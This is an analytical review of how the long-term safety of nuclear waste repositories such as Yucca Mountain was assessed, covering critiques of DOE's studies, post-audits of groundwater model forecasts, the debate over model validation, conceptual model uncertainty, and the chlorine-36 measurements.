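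She also overstates the volcanic risk. Using an annual probability of one in a million, she calls a dangerous event "virtually certain" during the repository's lifetime. In the next sentence she correctly gives the probability over 1,000 years as one in a thousand. Over 10,000 years it is about 1 percent, and even over a million years it is 63 percent. Her stronger evidence is that other assessors put the annual probability of volcanic disruption 100 to 1,000 times lower, which suggests that nobody knew it well.

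Shrader-Frechette also criticizes researchers for drawing conclusions about the whole site from as few as 2, 7, 20 or 29 boreholes or rock samples. Yet how easily water passes through the saturated rock varied by a factor of 100 million. In some studies rainwater evaporated before it got deep, but at one spot five feet of water entered the boreholes through cracks. Some researchers also measured how well radionuclides stick to crushed rock, which probably holds them better than the cracked but solid rock at the site.

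Shrader-Frechette compares this to describing a large library after examining a few dozen books. A few dozen books chosen at random would give a decent idea of the average book but would probably miss a rare one, and for a repository the rare places matter most. If fast channels run through 1 percent of a site, 29 randomly placed boreholes have about a 75 percent chance of missing all of them.

Shrader-Frechette also objects to relying on averages, because they conceal the shorter travel times. "Averages do not kill people," she writes. One group calculated a mean time of 43,000 years for water to travel from the repository to the water table, but about 1 percent of the calculated times were under 10,000 years.

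Assessors can fairly answer that they have to sample, and that too many boreholes would damage the barrier they are studying. Shrader-Frechette grants both points. She reasonably asks only that they state how far the sample might misrepresent the site.

Shrader-Frechette (1992), in *Risk Estimation and Expert Judgment*, distinguished faults in particular studies from a difficulty that any repository would face. The faults are poor samples, untested models and crude simplifications, which more careful work could correct. The difficulty is extrapolating from a decade or less of study to 10,000 years, and she thought it serious enough to count against all permanent burial for the time being.

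### Expert confidence in place of data

When critics questioned DOE's uncertain data and lack of pessimism, DOE replied that the evidence had produced "considerable, if not complete, confidence in the minds of responsible investigators". Shrader-Frechette calls this an appeal to authority, an argument that something is true because qualified people believe it.

DOE could say that every science relies on experts, and that somebody has to judge what nobody can measure. Shrader-Frechette accepts this if the experts broadly agree, other people can test their claims, and the judgement doesn't replace evidence that the experts could have collected. The last condition matters most here, because the assessors could have measured how much water was soaking into the mountain. She reports that the NRC made a related complaint in 1992, when it told DOE that its use of expert judgement did not generally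 follow the "good practices" in NRC documents.

*Burying Uncertainty* also cites evidence that experts are overconfident. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that technical training does not cure common errors in judging probabilities. The book also cites a well-known study of nuclear reactor safety, whose analysts gave ranges that they were 90 percent confident contained the true accident frequencies. All the frequencies later obtained from operating experience fell outside those ranges. Reactor analysts could discover such errors within a few decades, but predictions about a repository's distant future can't be checked that soon.

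### Value judgements and the burden of proof

Shrader-Frechette uses the term "methodological value judgement" for a choice about method that the data do not determine, such as how to fill a gap in the measurements or which cases to leave out. She finds these choices at every stage: deciding what counts as a risk, estimating its size, and deciding whether people should accept it.

In one of her examples, scientists had good data on cancers caused by high doses of radiation, but had to choose a curve to estimate the risk at low doses. For a dose of 10 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), one curve gave 560 extra cancers per million people and another gave 10,630. A National Academy committee saw no reason to prefer either curve at low doses.

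Another example concerns whether to accept a risk. The Ford Foundation and the Mitre Corporation, in one study, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, in another, used the same probabilities and consequences for reactor accidents. The Ford-Mitre group weighed each outcome by its probability and recommended nuclear power, while the Union of Concerned Scientists chose the option with the least bad worst case and advised against nuclear power.

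DOE told Yucca Mountain analysts that a "realistically conservative" value could lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Shrader-Frechette objects that this range covers only 68 percent of cases. She slightly exaggerates the problem. If the values follow a bell curve and the analyst chooses a value a full standard deviation in the pessimistic direction, only 16 percent of cases are worse, because the other 16 percent outside the range are better than average. But as she says, whether one in six is too many is a value judgement.

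Shrader-Frechette's view on the burden of proof depends on whether it is worse to call a safe site dangerous or a dangerous site safe. Scientists usually take more care to avoid reporting an effect that isn't real, but she argues that when public safety is at stake, assessors should take more care to avoid missing a real danger. Many of a repository's possible victims are not yet born, so they cannot consent to the risk or sue over it. She therefore wants the people who would bury the waste to bear the burden of proof. DOE's two-verdict rule put that burden on the site's critics, because it counted doubt in the site's favour.

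Shrader-Frechette isn't consistent about who should bear the burden of proof. Elsewhere in the book she says that putting it on either side is unfair, and that the decision should go to the side with the weightier evidence, as in a civil court. Her stricter position makes more sense for a hazard that would be very hard to undo. The licensing rules also put the burden on DOE, but require only a "reasonable expectation" of safety. In a related chapter, she writes that DOE's assessors "attempted to guarantee the impossible". Some of them did write as if they were guaranteeing safety, although the rules did not require a guarantee.

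She also suspected that politics had biased the studies, because in 1987 Congress told DOE to investigate only Yucca Mountain. *Underlying YM Interplay of Geology and Policy* also argues that politics influenced the science behind the site. It adds that new findings about the mountain later led policymakers to turn to engineered solutions.

### The plutonium at Maxey Flats

Shrader-Frechette's main example of a failed prediction concerns Maxey Flats, a burial ground for low-level waste in Kentucky that opened in the early 1960s. Workers put the waste, without canisters, in shallow trenches in shale that was supposed to be watertight. By her account, scientists predicted that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but it travelled two miles offsite in less than ten years. She says they were wrong by a factor of a million.

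Her numbers are inconsistent. Half an inch in 24,000 years is about 0.00002 inches a year, while two miles in ten years is about 12,700 inches a year, roughly 600 million times as fast.

The two-mile figure is also doubtful. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which studied the site for the NRC, reported that plutonium had moved "short distances" from a burial trench. It added that nobody had "unequivocally proved" whether waste had left the site underground, with the possible exception of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Surface water could still have carried plutonium off the site, since Shrader-Frechette mentions contaminated water overflowing there. But that would be little evidence of how fast plutonium moves through shale, which is what the prediction was about.

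The well observations at Maxey Flats are better evidence for Shrader-Frechette's argument than the movement of the plutonium. The geologist who first studied the site watched the wells for ten days, found them dry and concluded that water hardly moved through the rock. Other investigators later watched for a year, and some of the wells filled. The short test led to the wrong conclusion about water in cracked rock, regardless of how far the plutonium went. Shrader-Frechette acknowledges that Maxey Flats, with about 48 inches of rain a year, is very different from a deep repository in a desert. The Maxey Flats case can show that a way of reasoning is unsafe, but not how likely Yucca Mountain is to leak.

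Elsewhere, Shrader-Frechette applies the factor of a million to cancer deaths. Some assessors had compared the repository's long-term risk to that of natural uranium ore, which by one estimate causes 100 to 1,000 fatal cancers a year. If they were wrong by a factor of a million, she writes, the repository might cause 100 million to a billion a year. She admits that this may look hyperbolic. An error of that size could equally mean that the assessors had overestimated the risk, so ignorance of the true risk doesn't support predicting a billion deaths any more than it supports predicting none.

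### Whether waiting is safer

One reply is that refusing to bury the waste also carries risks. Muller & Associates' *The Witch of Yucca Mountain*, a magazine column about the general problem, says bluntly that "calling storage unacceptable is itself an unacceptable answer". It suggests aiming for a one-in-a-thousand chance of leakage instead of absolute security for 10,000 years.

Shrader-Frechette wants the waste kept above ground for about a century, in monitored facilities that host communities have agreed to, while scientists continue testing possible burial sites. People could then find and repair leaks, and use a better treatment if one were invented. The generation that produced the waste would also bear more of the burden.

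But this plan depends on predictions about institutions, and she supplies much of the evidence against those predictions. She cites an EPA warning that nobody can count on institutional safeguards beyond 100 years. Her plan barely fits within that limit, and her publisher, the University of California Press, describes it as a postponement of "at least a century". If governments then neglect the stores, the waste will be at the surface. Her account of DOE's failures includes the leak of more than 500,000 gallons of high-level waste at Hanford, in Washington state. That waste was in storage, not in a repository, and she acknowledges that DOE's existing sites were monitored facilities.

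She can reply that a forecast for a century is easier than one for 10,000 years, and that people can correct it as they go. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the total risk is lower. She says she only sketches the storage option, and she examines it much less closely than DOE's studies. Her criticisms give good reason to think DOE called the site suitable too early. To show that storage is safer, she would have to estimate the chance that its guardians fail, and hold that estimate to the standards she applies to DOE.

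## Groundwater forecasts checked against later events

Maxey Flats is a single case with doubtful numbers. Hydrologists have better records of predictions that went wrong, because they forecast water levels in heavily used aquifers and can check the forecasts against well measurements some years later, which they call a post-audit. The forecasts cover only a decade or two, but they used the same basic equations as repository models.

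Post-audits became evidence in a dispute that two hydrologists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) started with *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (Konikow and Bredehoeft, 1992). Drawing on Popper's view of science, they argued that a groundwater model embodies hypotheses about a site, which hydrologists can test and sometimes invalidate but can't validate. They supported the argument with case histories from an aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and a desert valley in California. They still considered models valuable and expected modellers to learn from their errors.

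### The three cases

The Dakota aquifer is a layer of sandstone under South Dakota and neighbouring states. The geologist N. H. Darton described it as a classic artesian aquifer, in which water enters the sandstone on high ground and flows to lower ground, kept under pressure by the shale above. Later regional studies did not support this description, according to the Kansas Geological Survey. Bredehoeft, Neuzil and Milly (1983), in *Regional flow in the Dakota aquifer*, concluded that leakage through the shale dominates the flow.

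Wells and other outlets had discharged an estimated 19.7 cubic kilometres of water by 1980, and only about 2 percent of it came from water stored in the sandstone, according to The Groundwater Project's *Storage Depletion in a Thick Confining Layer*. Most of the rest leaked in from the beds above and below. A modeller who treated the shale as watertight would have left out nearly all of this water. Bredehoeft and his co-authors also tested their new concept by simulating how sulfate moves through the system. They could explain its present distribution reasonably well, which supports the concept better than another match to water levels would have.

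The New Mexico case concerns an actual repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), which the government dug in deep salt beds for plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work. Around 1987, brine was seeping into the new tunnels. Bredehoeft, then on a committee reviewing the project, suggested that the salt was slightly permeable and perhaps full of brine, and he calculated the inflow with Darcy's law. In a rival explanation, the brine in undisturbed salt is held in separate pores and escapes only because digging a tunnel damages the nearby salt and connects the pores.

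The National Research Council's *Brine Inflow to Excavations in the Salado* (1996) compares the two. Calculations with Darcy's law reproduced the general pattern of flow into boreholes, but only by assuming that the salt and brine could store far more fluid under pressure than their compressibility allows. The brine's chemistry was also hard to reconcile with Bredehoeft's account, because samples taken tens of centimetres apart differed in composition, whereas 230 million years of diffusion through connected pores should have evened out such differences over hundreds of metres. The council suggested a compromise in which brine flows through thin layers of another mineral, anhydrite, while the salt between them is impermeable.

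Other teams working on the WIPP experiments didn't settle the matter. Webb (1992) reported in *Brine Inflow Sensitivity Study for Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Boreholes* that a simple Darcy model had "limited success" with some of the recent data. A Dutch team concluded in RIVM's *INTRAVAL phase 2, test case WIPP-I Modeling brine migration in rock salt* that Darcy's law applies, provided the model also includes changes in the salt's structure.

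The choice of concept affects the long-term prediction, because connected pores could keep supplying brine from far away, while isolated pores could supply it only from the damaged zone. The choice may not affect safety much, however. The council calculated that even if the salt is permeable, only about 200 litres of brine would enter each metre of tunnel over 100 years, enough to cover the floor of a room 10 metres wide to a depth of 2 cm.

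In California's Coachella Valley, water levels had been falling for decades because of pumping, and local agencies began letting Colorado River water soak into the ground to replace some of it. In 1978 L. A. Swain of the USGS forecast that without this recharge the water level around Palm Springs would fall another 200 feet by 2000. With recharge rising to 61,200 acre-feet a year, Swain expected a fall of only about 20 feet. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

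Reichard and Meadows (1992), in *Evaluation of a Ground-Water Flow and Transport Model*, tested Swain's model against measurements from 1979 to 1986. By 1985–86 the water level near the recharge ponds had risen by 300 to 400 feet. To match the well measurements, they had to make the model's aquifer thicker and raise its storage coefficient from Swain's 0.02 to between 0.10 and 0.15. A foot of added water raises the water level by 50 feet at Swain's value, but by only 7 to 10 feet at the higher values. More water had also flowed in from streams and a mountain pass than earlier studies estimated, because these years were wetter. The recharged water seemed to move much faster near the top of the aquifer than lower down, which a two-dimensional model could not represent.

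### Four forecasts and their errors

A hydrologist calibrated a groundwater model of central Arizona on an unusually long record, about 40 years of data from 1923 to 1964, and predicted how water levels would change from 1965 to 1974. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, compared the predictions with measurements from 77 wells and found a poor correlation. The predicted declines were on average 73 feet too large, and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet.

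The modeller had assumed far too much pumping, and Konikow found that this could account for the average error. But the predicted water levels were not worst where the pumping estimates were worst, so something else was probably wrong too. Perhaps it was the use of a two-dimensional model for a three-dimensional aquifer, or the neglect of land sinking as water left the ground. The published figures give a rough idea of how much each problem mattered. The average error of 73 feet accounts for about 70 percent of the mean squared error (73² ÷ (73² + 47²)). The scatter of 47 feet accounts for the other 30 percent, and would have remained even if the average error had been corrected.

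This complicates the appeal to Popper. A forecast combines a model with a guess about the future, so a bad forecast doesn't refute the model until someone has worked out how much of the error came from the guess. Konikow could separate the two because records existed of how much water farmers and cities had pumped.

In the Arkansas River valley in Colorado, hydrologists calibrated a model of an 18-km stretch on one year of data, from 1971–72, and forecast water levels and groundwater salinity. By 1982 the water levels agreed well with the forecast, but the salinity did not. Person and Konikow (1986), in *Recalibration and predictive reliability of a solute-transport model*, improved the model by adding the movement of salt through the soil above the water table and re-examined a formula for estimating salinity from electrical conductance. When they repeated the 1971–72 inputs year after year,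 the calculated salinity for 1982 was still about 10 percent too low. When they used the measured salinity of the surface water for each year, it came within 3 percent. Neither figure measures forecast accuracy, because they already knew the outcome when they revised the model. They estimated that calibrating the salinity part of the model properly would take at least four years of sampling, although one year had been enough for water levels.

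A 1965 forecast for the Blue River basin in Nebraska predicted groundwater-level declines for 1982 of roughly the right size. Alley and Emery (1986), in *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska*, found that the modeller had assumed too little pumping, which should have made the predicted declines too small, yet they were too large. The storage coefficient was probably too low, and the model took almost all the pumped water from storage in the aquifer when much of it probably came from elsewhere, including streams. According to USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources*, the forecast would have been much worse if the modeller had known the true pumping. Comparing only the predicted and measured declines would therefore have made the model seem more reliable than it was.

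| Forecast and post-audit | Wrong or incomplete concept | Wrong assumption about the future | Wrong parameter or input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Arizona, 1965–74 (Konikow) | Possibly two-dimensional flow and no land subsidence | Too much pumping | None identified |
| Arkansas River, 1971–82 (Person and Konikow) | No salt movement through the soil above the water table | One year's surface-water salinity as a guide to ten | Doubtful formula for salinity |
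| Blue River, 1965–82 (Alley and Emery) | Too little water from streams and other sources | Too little pumping | Storage coefficient too low |
| Coachella Valley, 1979–86 (Reichard and Meadows) | Two-dimensional flow; model stopped short of the aquifer's true boundary | Drier years than those that followed | Storage coefficient too low |

Mary Anderson and William Woessner reviewed five post-audits in *The role of the postaudit in model validation* (1992). They found the forecasts generally inaccurate, partly because of errors in the conceptual models and partly because of poor assumptions about future pumping and recharge.

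The columns of the table overlap, since an apparent error in a storage coefficient may come from a wrong idea about how the aquifer takes in water. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Hydrologists can correct for pumping afterwards by rerunning the model with the actual figures, and more measurements of the same kind will usually improve a parameter. A wrong concept is harder to detect because calibration can hide it. Bredehoeft's *The conceptualization model problem* (2005) reports that limited data suggest new evidence overturns the concept in 20 to 30 percent of model analyses.

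USGS also says modellers often miss these errors because the calibration period was too short, or had too little pumping, to reveal processes that became important once pumping increased. When the modeller calibrated the 1965 Blue River model, for instance, water levels had fallen significantly only in the north of the basin. At the Ravnik well field in Croatia, calibration gave a very low rate of infiltration when pumping began, but the rate slowly rose as pumping continued, according to *Post Audit Analysis of a Groundwater Level Prediction Model* (2013).

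### Forecasts that did better

Some forecasts have served their purpose despite large errors. Engineers at a military ammunition plant used a model to design a system of wells that would keep contaminated groundwater from spreading. *A post audit of a model-designed ground water extraction system* (Andersen and Lu, 2003) found that, about a year after the system started, it contained the water over the required area. The original estimates of the aquifer's properties were probably wrong by a factor of two to five, but the design left enough room for error.

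In a more recent Danish case, hydrologists predicted how much water builders would have to pump out to lower the shallow water table for a planned motorway at Silkeborg. Kidmose, Troldborg and Refsgaard (2023), in *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions*, found that the prediction was close to what happened. They then built two revised models, one with the geology corrected using the slopes exposed by the excavation, and another that was also calibrated to the pumping and water levels recorded during construction.

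The revised models gave a wider range of possible outcomes than the original, so the hydrologists had predicted the amount well but had been too sure of it. Better information didn't improve every measure of fit. Correcting the geology reduced the typical error in water levels from 2.38 to 1.79 metres, but adding the construction data raised it to 2.26. Some parameters remained almost unknown. In two of the three models, the 95 percent confidence limits for how easily water passes through the glacial clay spanned more than 25 powers of ten. A forecast can still be accurate if it doesn't depend much on such a parameter.

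Kidmose and colleagues propose four steps for future post-audits:

1. Test the original predictions against the new data.
2. Estimate how uncertain the original predictions were, for example by running the model many times with different inputs.
3. Revise the concept and the calibration in the light of what the new data show.
4. Make the predictions again with the revised model and estimate their uncertainty.

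A forecaster can be right by luck, so the useful part is comparing the second step with the fourth, which shows whether the original margin of error was wide enough. A repository developer could follow the protocol only for short-term predictions, such as how much water seeps into an open tunnel, but would learn whether its stated uncertainties tend to be too narrow.

### The case for and against "validated"

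The French hydrogeologists de Marsily, Combes and Goblet published a reply to Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992. Vazken Andréassian, a hydrologist who works mainly on rivers, quotes and reassesses the exchange in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (2023). The reply distinguishes a model's foundations from its details. Nobody seriously expects the conservation of mass to be refuted, and Darcy's law summarises a huge number of observations and errs in only "a few very special cases". But the layout of the rock layers and the parameters are uncertain, which is why hydrologists should test models on data they did not use for calibration. Passing such a test justifies more confidence in a model.

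The post-audits mostly support the French authors' view of the foundations. The auditors did not blame Darcy's law or the conservation of mass for the failure of any of the four forecasts above. But the forecasts still failed. The Blue River model, for example, conserved mass but took the water from the wrong places. A repository may also well be one of the special cases, because developers look for rock through which water hardly moves. At WIPP, experts disagreed about whether brine flows through undisturbed salt at all.

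In their rejoinder, Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that post-audits are useful but repeated their warning that the word "valid" misleads the public. They added that it makes hydrogeologists "look foolish to our scientific colleagues". In a 1993 editorial, *Ground-water models: Validate or invalidate*, they argued that no number of caveats will remove the "aura of correctness" that the word gives a model.

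In February 1993 their employer, the USGS, agreed and told staff in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) to adopt terms the two had proposed, such as "model evaluation" and "history matching". The memorandum conceded that changing the words does not affect how much confidence a model deserves, but said the right words might remind readers and modellers how much confidence is warranted.

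By then the two sides mostly agreed on practice, since both wanted modellers to compare predictions with new data. Andréassian complains that neither side defined "valid" clearly. Konikow and Bredehoeft took validation to mean a process that could "guarantee" a correct representation of the physical world, which no test can do, while the French authors meant only that it increases confidence. Andréassian quotes a workable compromise from Refsgaard and Knudsen (1996), who call a model of a particular site validated if its predictions stay within acceptable limits of error for a period outside the calibration period. This definition works for a river or a well field, but not for a repository's distant future.

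A test's difficulty matters more than its name. Andréassian describes four levels of test that the hydrologist Vit Klemeš proposed in 1986. The easiest is to calibrate the model on one period and test it on another. A harder one is to transfer the model to a neighbouring river basin. The modeller can also calibrate on wet years and test on dry ones, or change both the basin and the climate at once. Konikow and Bredehoeft would presumably have liked these tests, since a model can easily fail them. Klemeš later told Andréassian that he had always expected modellers, especially those with a product to sell, to avoid the tests because "they would not pass".

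Andréassian concludes that validation is possible and necessary, but that hydrologists should judge separately how well a model predicts and how well it explains, since a model can predict well without explaining well. Separate judgments suit river forecasting, where a modeller can trust a formula that nobody fully understands because it has worked on many rivers for many years. A repository modeller has no such record, so the case for a long-term prediction depends on the explanation, which is harder to confirm. Andréassian admits that his definition favours river hydrologists' view of models.

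### From ten years to ten thousand

The failed forecasts for pumped aquifers partly overstate the problem for a repository. Much of the error came from guesses about how much water people would pump, and a deep repository may have no large wells nearby. A regulator also doesn't need an accurate water level at each of 77 wells. As at the ammunition plant, a prediction can be wrong by a factor of five and still support the right decision if the margin is large, and it is large in DOE's results for Yucca Mountain.

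That reassurance is limited, partly because people pump water even near WIPP. When a private well lowered water levels at the site over nine months, modellers tried to estimate the pumping rate from the drop. In most cases the calculated and measured drops agreed to within five metres, according to *Anthropogenic influences on groundwater* (2017). But an averaged model fitted best with a pumping rate of 30 gallons a minute, while the best of 100 individual versions fitted more closely with a rate of 79. A model based on a wrong concept can also be off by much more than a factor of five, as the earlier example of pores and cracks showed.

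In other respects, a repository's future is harder to predict than the post-audits suggest. The Arizona modeller had 40 years of data for a ten-year forecast, whereas a repository developer has decades of data for a forecast of millennia. Water levels also respond strongly to pumping within months or years, so hydrologists can learn from the response. In very tight rock the response is small and slow, which is partly why estimates of the permeability of WIPP salt range over a factor of 1,000. Slow leakage like that through the Dakota shale could go unnoticed in a short test and still matter over thousands of years.

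A repository also adds heat and open tunnels, which change the conditions that modellers studied at the site. The Arkansas River case is another reason for caution, because the water-level forecast succeeded but the salinity forecast failed. Forecasting the dose from a repository is more like forecasting salinity, since the dose depends on what the water carries as well as on the water itself.

These cases are too few, and too far from a random sample, to show how often groundwater models fail. Kidmose and colleagues, who say a lack of post-audits prompted their work, list only about ten earlier ones, going back to 1985. New ones still appear occasionally, such as the South Australian Department for Environment and Water's *Uley South groundwater model* (2024). Konikow wrote or co-wrote audits of three of the four forecasts in the table, and all four concern irrigated or fast-growing areas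 where people had reason to keep measuring. This selection could bias the results in either direction. Hydrologists may be more likely to re-examine a forecast that has visibly failed, as on the Arkansas River, while modellers who suspect theirs did badly have little reason to check.

The post-audits show that a repository developer can't assume a model that has matched decades of measurements will keep matching them. In central Arizona, such a model stopped doing so within ten years. A developer can argue that its rock is simpler or its conditions steadier, but showing this requires evidence about the site that a good calibration doesn't provide.

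## Uncertainty about the right model and uncertainty about its numbers

DOE's analysts ran their chain of models hundreds of times with different inputs, and the spread of the results showed how much the dose depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely. Uncertainty about these numbers is called parameter uncertainty. Repeated sampling expresses it well, but only for things that the modeller has allowed to vary. If the modeller assumes in every run that water seeps through the pores of the rock, when it actually flows down cracks, all the results will be wrong and more runs won't reveal the mistake.

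Hydrologists use the term "conceptual uncertainty" for uncertainty about which processes are at work. It isn't sharply separate from uncertainty about a model's numbers, because a modeller who can't decide whether water flows through pores or cracks can build one larger model that contains both, with a parameter for the share of each. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*, describe this as the usual approach of modellers who work with a single model. It fails once the model becomes too large for anyone to estimate its parameters. They also reviewed 59 studies that compared several groundwater models, and found little agreement on what counts as a different concept. Some researchers only redrew the zones of permeability, while others changed the processes.

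Staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission were worried enough about conceptual uncertainty to commission a study from the hydrologists Shlomo Neuman and Peter Wierenga. In the resulting report, *A Comprehensive Strategy of Hydrogeologic Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis for Nuclear Facilities* (2003), Neuman and Wierenga concluded that a wrong conceptual model typically causes much larger errors than poor parameter values do, yet most analyses examine only the parameters.

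### Averaging over rival models

Neuman and Wierenga's remedy is to calibrate several models, drop any that cannot match the data, and combine the rest. Each remaining model gets a weight, which is its probability of being right given the data, and the weights add up to 1. Then

average prediction = sum over the models of (weight × that model's prediction)

total variance = sum of (weight × variance within that model) + sum of (weight × (that model's prediction − average prediction)²)

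Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The first sum in the second formula is the parameter uncertainty, averaged over the models. The second sum is the disagreement between the models, and it is zero if the analyst uses only one model.

In an invented example, water moves slowly through rock in model A and quickly through fractures in model B. Travel times vary so widely that it is easier to use their base-10 logarithms, so 3 means 1,000 years and 4 means 10,000 years. Model A predicts 4.5 (about 32,000 years) and model B predicts 2.0 (100 years), both with a standard deviation of 0.3, or roughly a factor of two either way. The analyst thinks A is probably right, so she gives it a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1.

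The average prediction is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 4.25. The variance within the models is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance between them is 0.9 × (4.5 − 4.25)² + 0.1 × (2.0 − 4.25)² = 0.5625. The total variance is 0.6525, and about 86 percent of it comes from the difference between the models, which sampling the parameters of model A would not reveal.

| Models used | Average (log10 years) | Standard deviation | Chance of travel in under 1,000 years |
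|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4.5 | 0.30 | about 3 in 10 million |
| A and B, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 4.25 | 0.81 | about 1 in 10 |
| A and B, equal weights | 3.25 | 1.29 | about 1 in 2 |

Suppose more drilling halves the standard deviation within each model but doesn't show which model is right. The overall standard deviation falls only from 0.81 to 0.76, and the chance of a journey under 1,000 years stays at 1 in 10. An analyst who used only model A would see that chance shrink to almost zero, and would become far more confident without any new evidence that model A is right.

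The average can be misleading because, with equal weights, it corresponds to a travel time of about 1,800 years, which is extremely unlikely under either model. Reporting the two predictions separately is more useful.

In real cases, both kinds of uncertainty can matter. Neuman and Wierenga describe a study of an industrial solvent in groundwater in which the predicted concentrations ranged over several powers of ten, and both the parameters and the choice of model contributed significantly to that range.

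In the example, the chance of fast travel is almost equal to the weight on model B. The formula is uncontroversial, so the argument is about where the weights come from.

### How often new data overturn the concept

One could try to take the weights from experience. Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, pointed out that analysts choose a concept before they calibrate. He later estimated that new data overturn 20 to 30 percent of these choices, which suggests how often analysts choose badly. He calls this a "surprise" and counts only cases where the new data make the prevailing concept invalid, not those where the parameter values just need improving.

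The limited data behind the estimate may include the post-audits of central Arizona, the Blue River and the Coachella Valley, which Bredehoeft cites. If so, the estimate shares their selection bias. It also depends on someone's judgment of whether a change is a new concept or a repair of the old one.

A surprise also requires somebody to collect new data. If only half of all wrong concepts are ever discovered, a surprise rate of 20 to 30 percent means that 40 to 60 percent of concepts were wrong. But a wrong concept may do no harm, as the small calculated inflow of brine at WIPP suggests.

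So the figure can't be used as the weight on any particular rival model, but it does make a probability like 3 in 10 million, calculated from one model, very hard to believe. Bredehoeft, in *The conceptualization model problem*, sees no ready remedy except to gather as many different kinds of data as possible and stay willing to change the concept. He thinks the problem is worse for long-term predictions but does not conclude that models are useless.

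Neuman commented on *From Models to Performance Assessment* in 2004, but he explained his position more fully in the strategy he and Wierenga had already written for the NRC. That strategy lets modellers carry several conceptual models through to the final prediction instead of choosing one.

Neuman and Wierenga compared several models of a farm research site in Arizona. Public records suggested fairly uniform sandy loam down to about 16 metres and a water table at about 22 metres, but data from the site itself showed ten layers of four soil types and a second body of water perched at about 13 metres. A model with uneven layers did best. After they calibrated it on one irrigation experiment, it reproduced the water content in another. This was a success for comparing rival models, though the test covered weeks rather than millennia.

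### How much water flows through Yucca Mountain

The repository design at Yucca Mountain puts the waste about 300 metres below the surface and well above the water table, so a great deal depends on how much rainwater reaches it. In *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain*, Flint, Flint and colleagues trace how estimates of that amount changed.

In the first detailed account, from 1983, geologists assumed that about 3 percent of the rain, or 6 millimetres a year, soaks in and runs down through fractures in the hard rock where the waste would go. A year later, hydrologists proposed that a softer layer above diverts most of the water sideways, so that at most 0.5 millimetres a year reaches the repository, moving slowly through the pores. The second account dominated the project for about ten years.

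| Date | Basis of the estimate | Water at repository depth (mm a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Geologists' first detailed concept | about 6 |
| 1984 | Concept with sideways diversion | up to 0.5 |
| 1991 | DOE performance assessment | average of 1 |
| 1995 | DOE performance assessment, present climate | 0.01 to 0.05, or 0.5 to 2 |
| 1996 | Borehole temperatures and perched water | 5 to 10 |

The figures for the two assessments come from *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues, 2014). The 1995 assessment had two ranges because its analysts used two alternative estimates of how much rain soaks in.

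The 1991 assessment included uncertainty about the flow. Flint and colleagues report that its analysts put the chance of more than 3 millimetres a year at under 1 percent. Rechard and colleagues describe the distribution as exponential with an average of 1 millimetre, which would make that chance about 5 percent, and the chance of more than 5 millimetres about 0.7 percent. On either account, the analysts had considered a flow of 5 to 10 millimetres, the later estimate, very improbable, even though their distribution was also meant to cover a wetter future climate.

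The low estimate lasted partly because two modellers argued in 1985 that fractures carry water only once the surrounding rock is saturated. Measurements showed that the rock was not saturated, so little water seemed to be coming down. When hydrologists later mapped how much rain soaks in and put the higher figures into the models, the simulated rock became far wetter than the real rock.

Some modellers responded by reducing the water flow to suit the model. One team lowered it to an average of 1 millimetre a year, while conceding that there was too much evidence for higher rates to ignore. Others changed the model instead, cutting the simulated contact area between fractures and rock by a factor of 100 so that water could run down the fractures without soaking in. One of them later suggested a factor of at least 10,000. Although this was also an adjustment to make the model fit, borehole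 temperatures and pockets of perched water independently supported the higher flow, which is a good reason to prefer changing the model.

Even the later figures are indirect. In a background document, the EPA noted that there was no reliable way to measure the flow directly.

More water in fractures isn't necessarily worse for safety. One geologist argued in 1983 that fast drainage would be an advantage because the water would touch the canisters for less time. But Rechard and colleagues found that uncertainty about the flow was usually an important source of uncertainty in the calculated releases and doses.

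### Chlorine-36 in the tunnel

Scientists could tell little about how fast the fastest water travels from an average flow of a few millimetres a year, so they looked for chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine that atmospheric nuclear tests released in large amounts in the 1950s and early 1960s. They treated more than 1,250 atoms of chlorine-36 per million billion atoms of chlorine as a sign of water that had fallen since the tests.

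In the late 1990s, scientists at Los Alamos washed salts out of rock from a tunnel at repository depth. They found high ratios of chlorine-36 to total chlorine in 37 of 288 samples, or 13 percent, often near faults. Small amounts of water had apparently travelled 200 to 300 metres down within 50 years. DOE wanted an independent check. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2006) describes it.

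The USGS drilled 50 new boreholes in two parts of the tunnel where Los Alamos had found many high ratios, and analyzed the samples with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They first ground up the rock, which released old chlorine from inside it and diluted any signal. With a gentler rinse, 34 samples from around one fault gave ratios between 137 and 615, all well below the threshold.

Los Alamos then analysed seven samples from an older set of cores near the same fault and got values of 1,016 to 8,558. Livermore analysed six samples from that set and got 226 to 717. But the two laboratories' results agreed when they separately processed rinses that the USGS had prepared from the new cores. This agreement makes a simple measurement error less likely, but contamination, sample preparation or real differences between pieces of rock could still explain the conflicting results.

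DOE then paid for a third study, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. Ciedziel (2006), in *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon*, reports that some early results were unreasonably high and that the team had to move to another laboratory to control contamination. The team analysed only seven rock samples there before the project ended. One had a ratio of 1,590, above the threshold, while another from the same fault had 1,160. There was no time to repeat the measurement. The team also could not properly re-examine the original evidence, because earlier studies had used up most of the samples. Others were in a trailer that was infested with rodents and had been sprayed with chlorine bleach.

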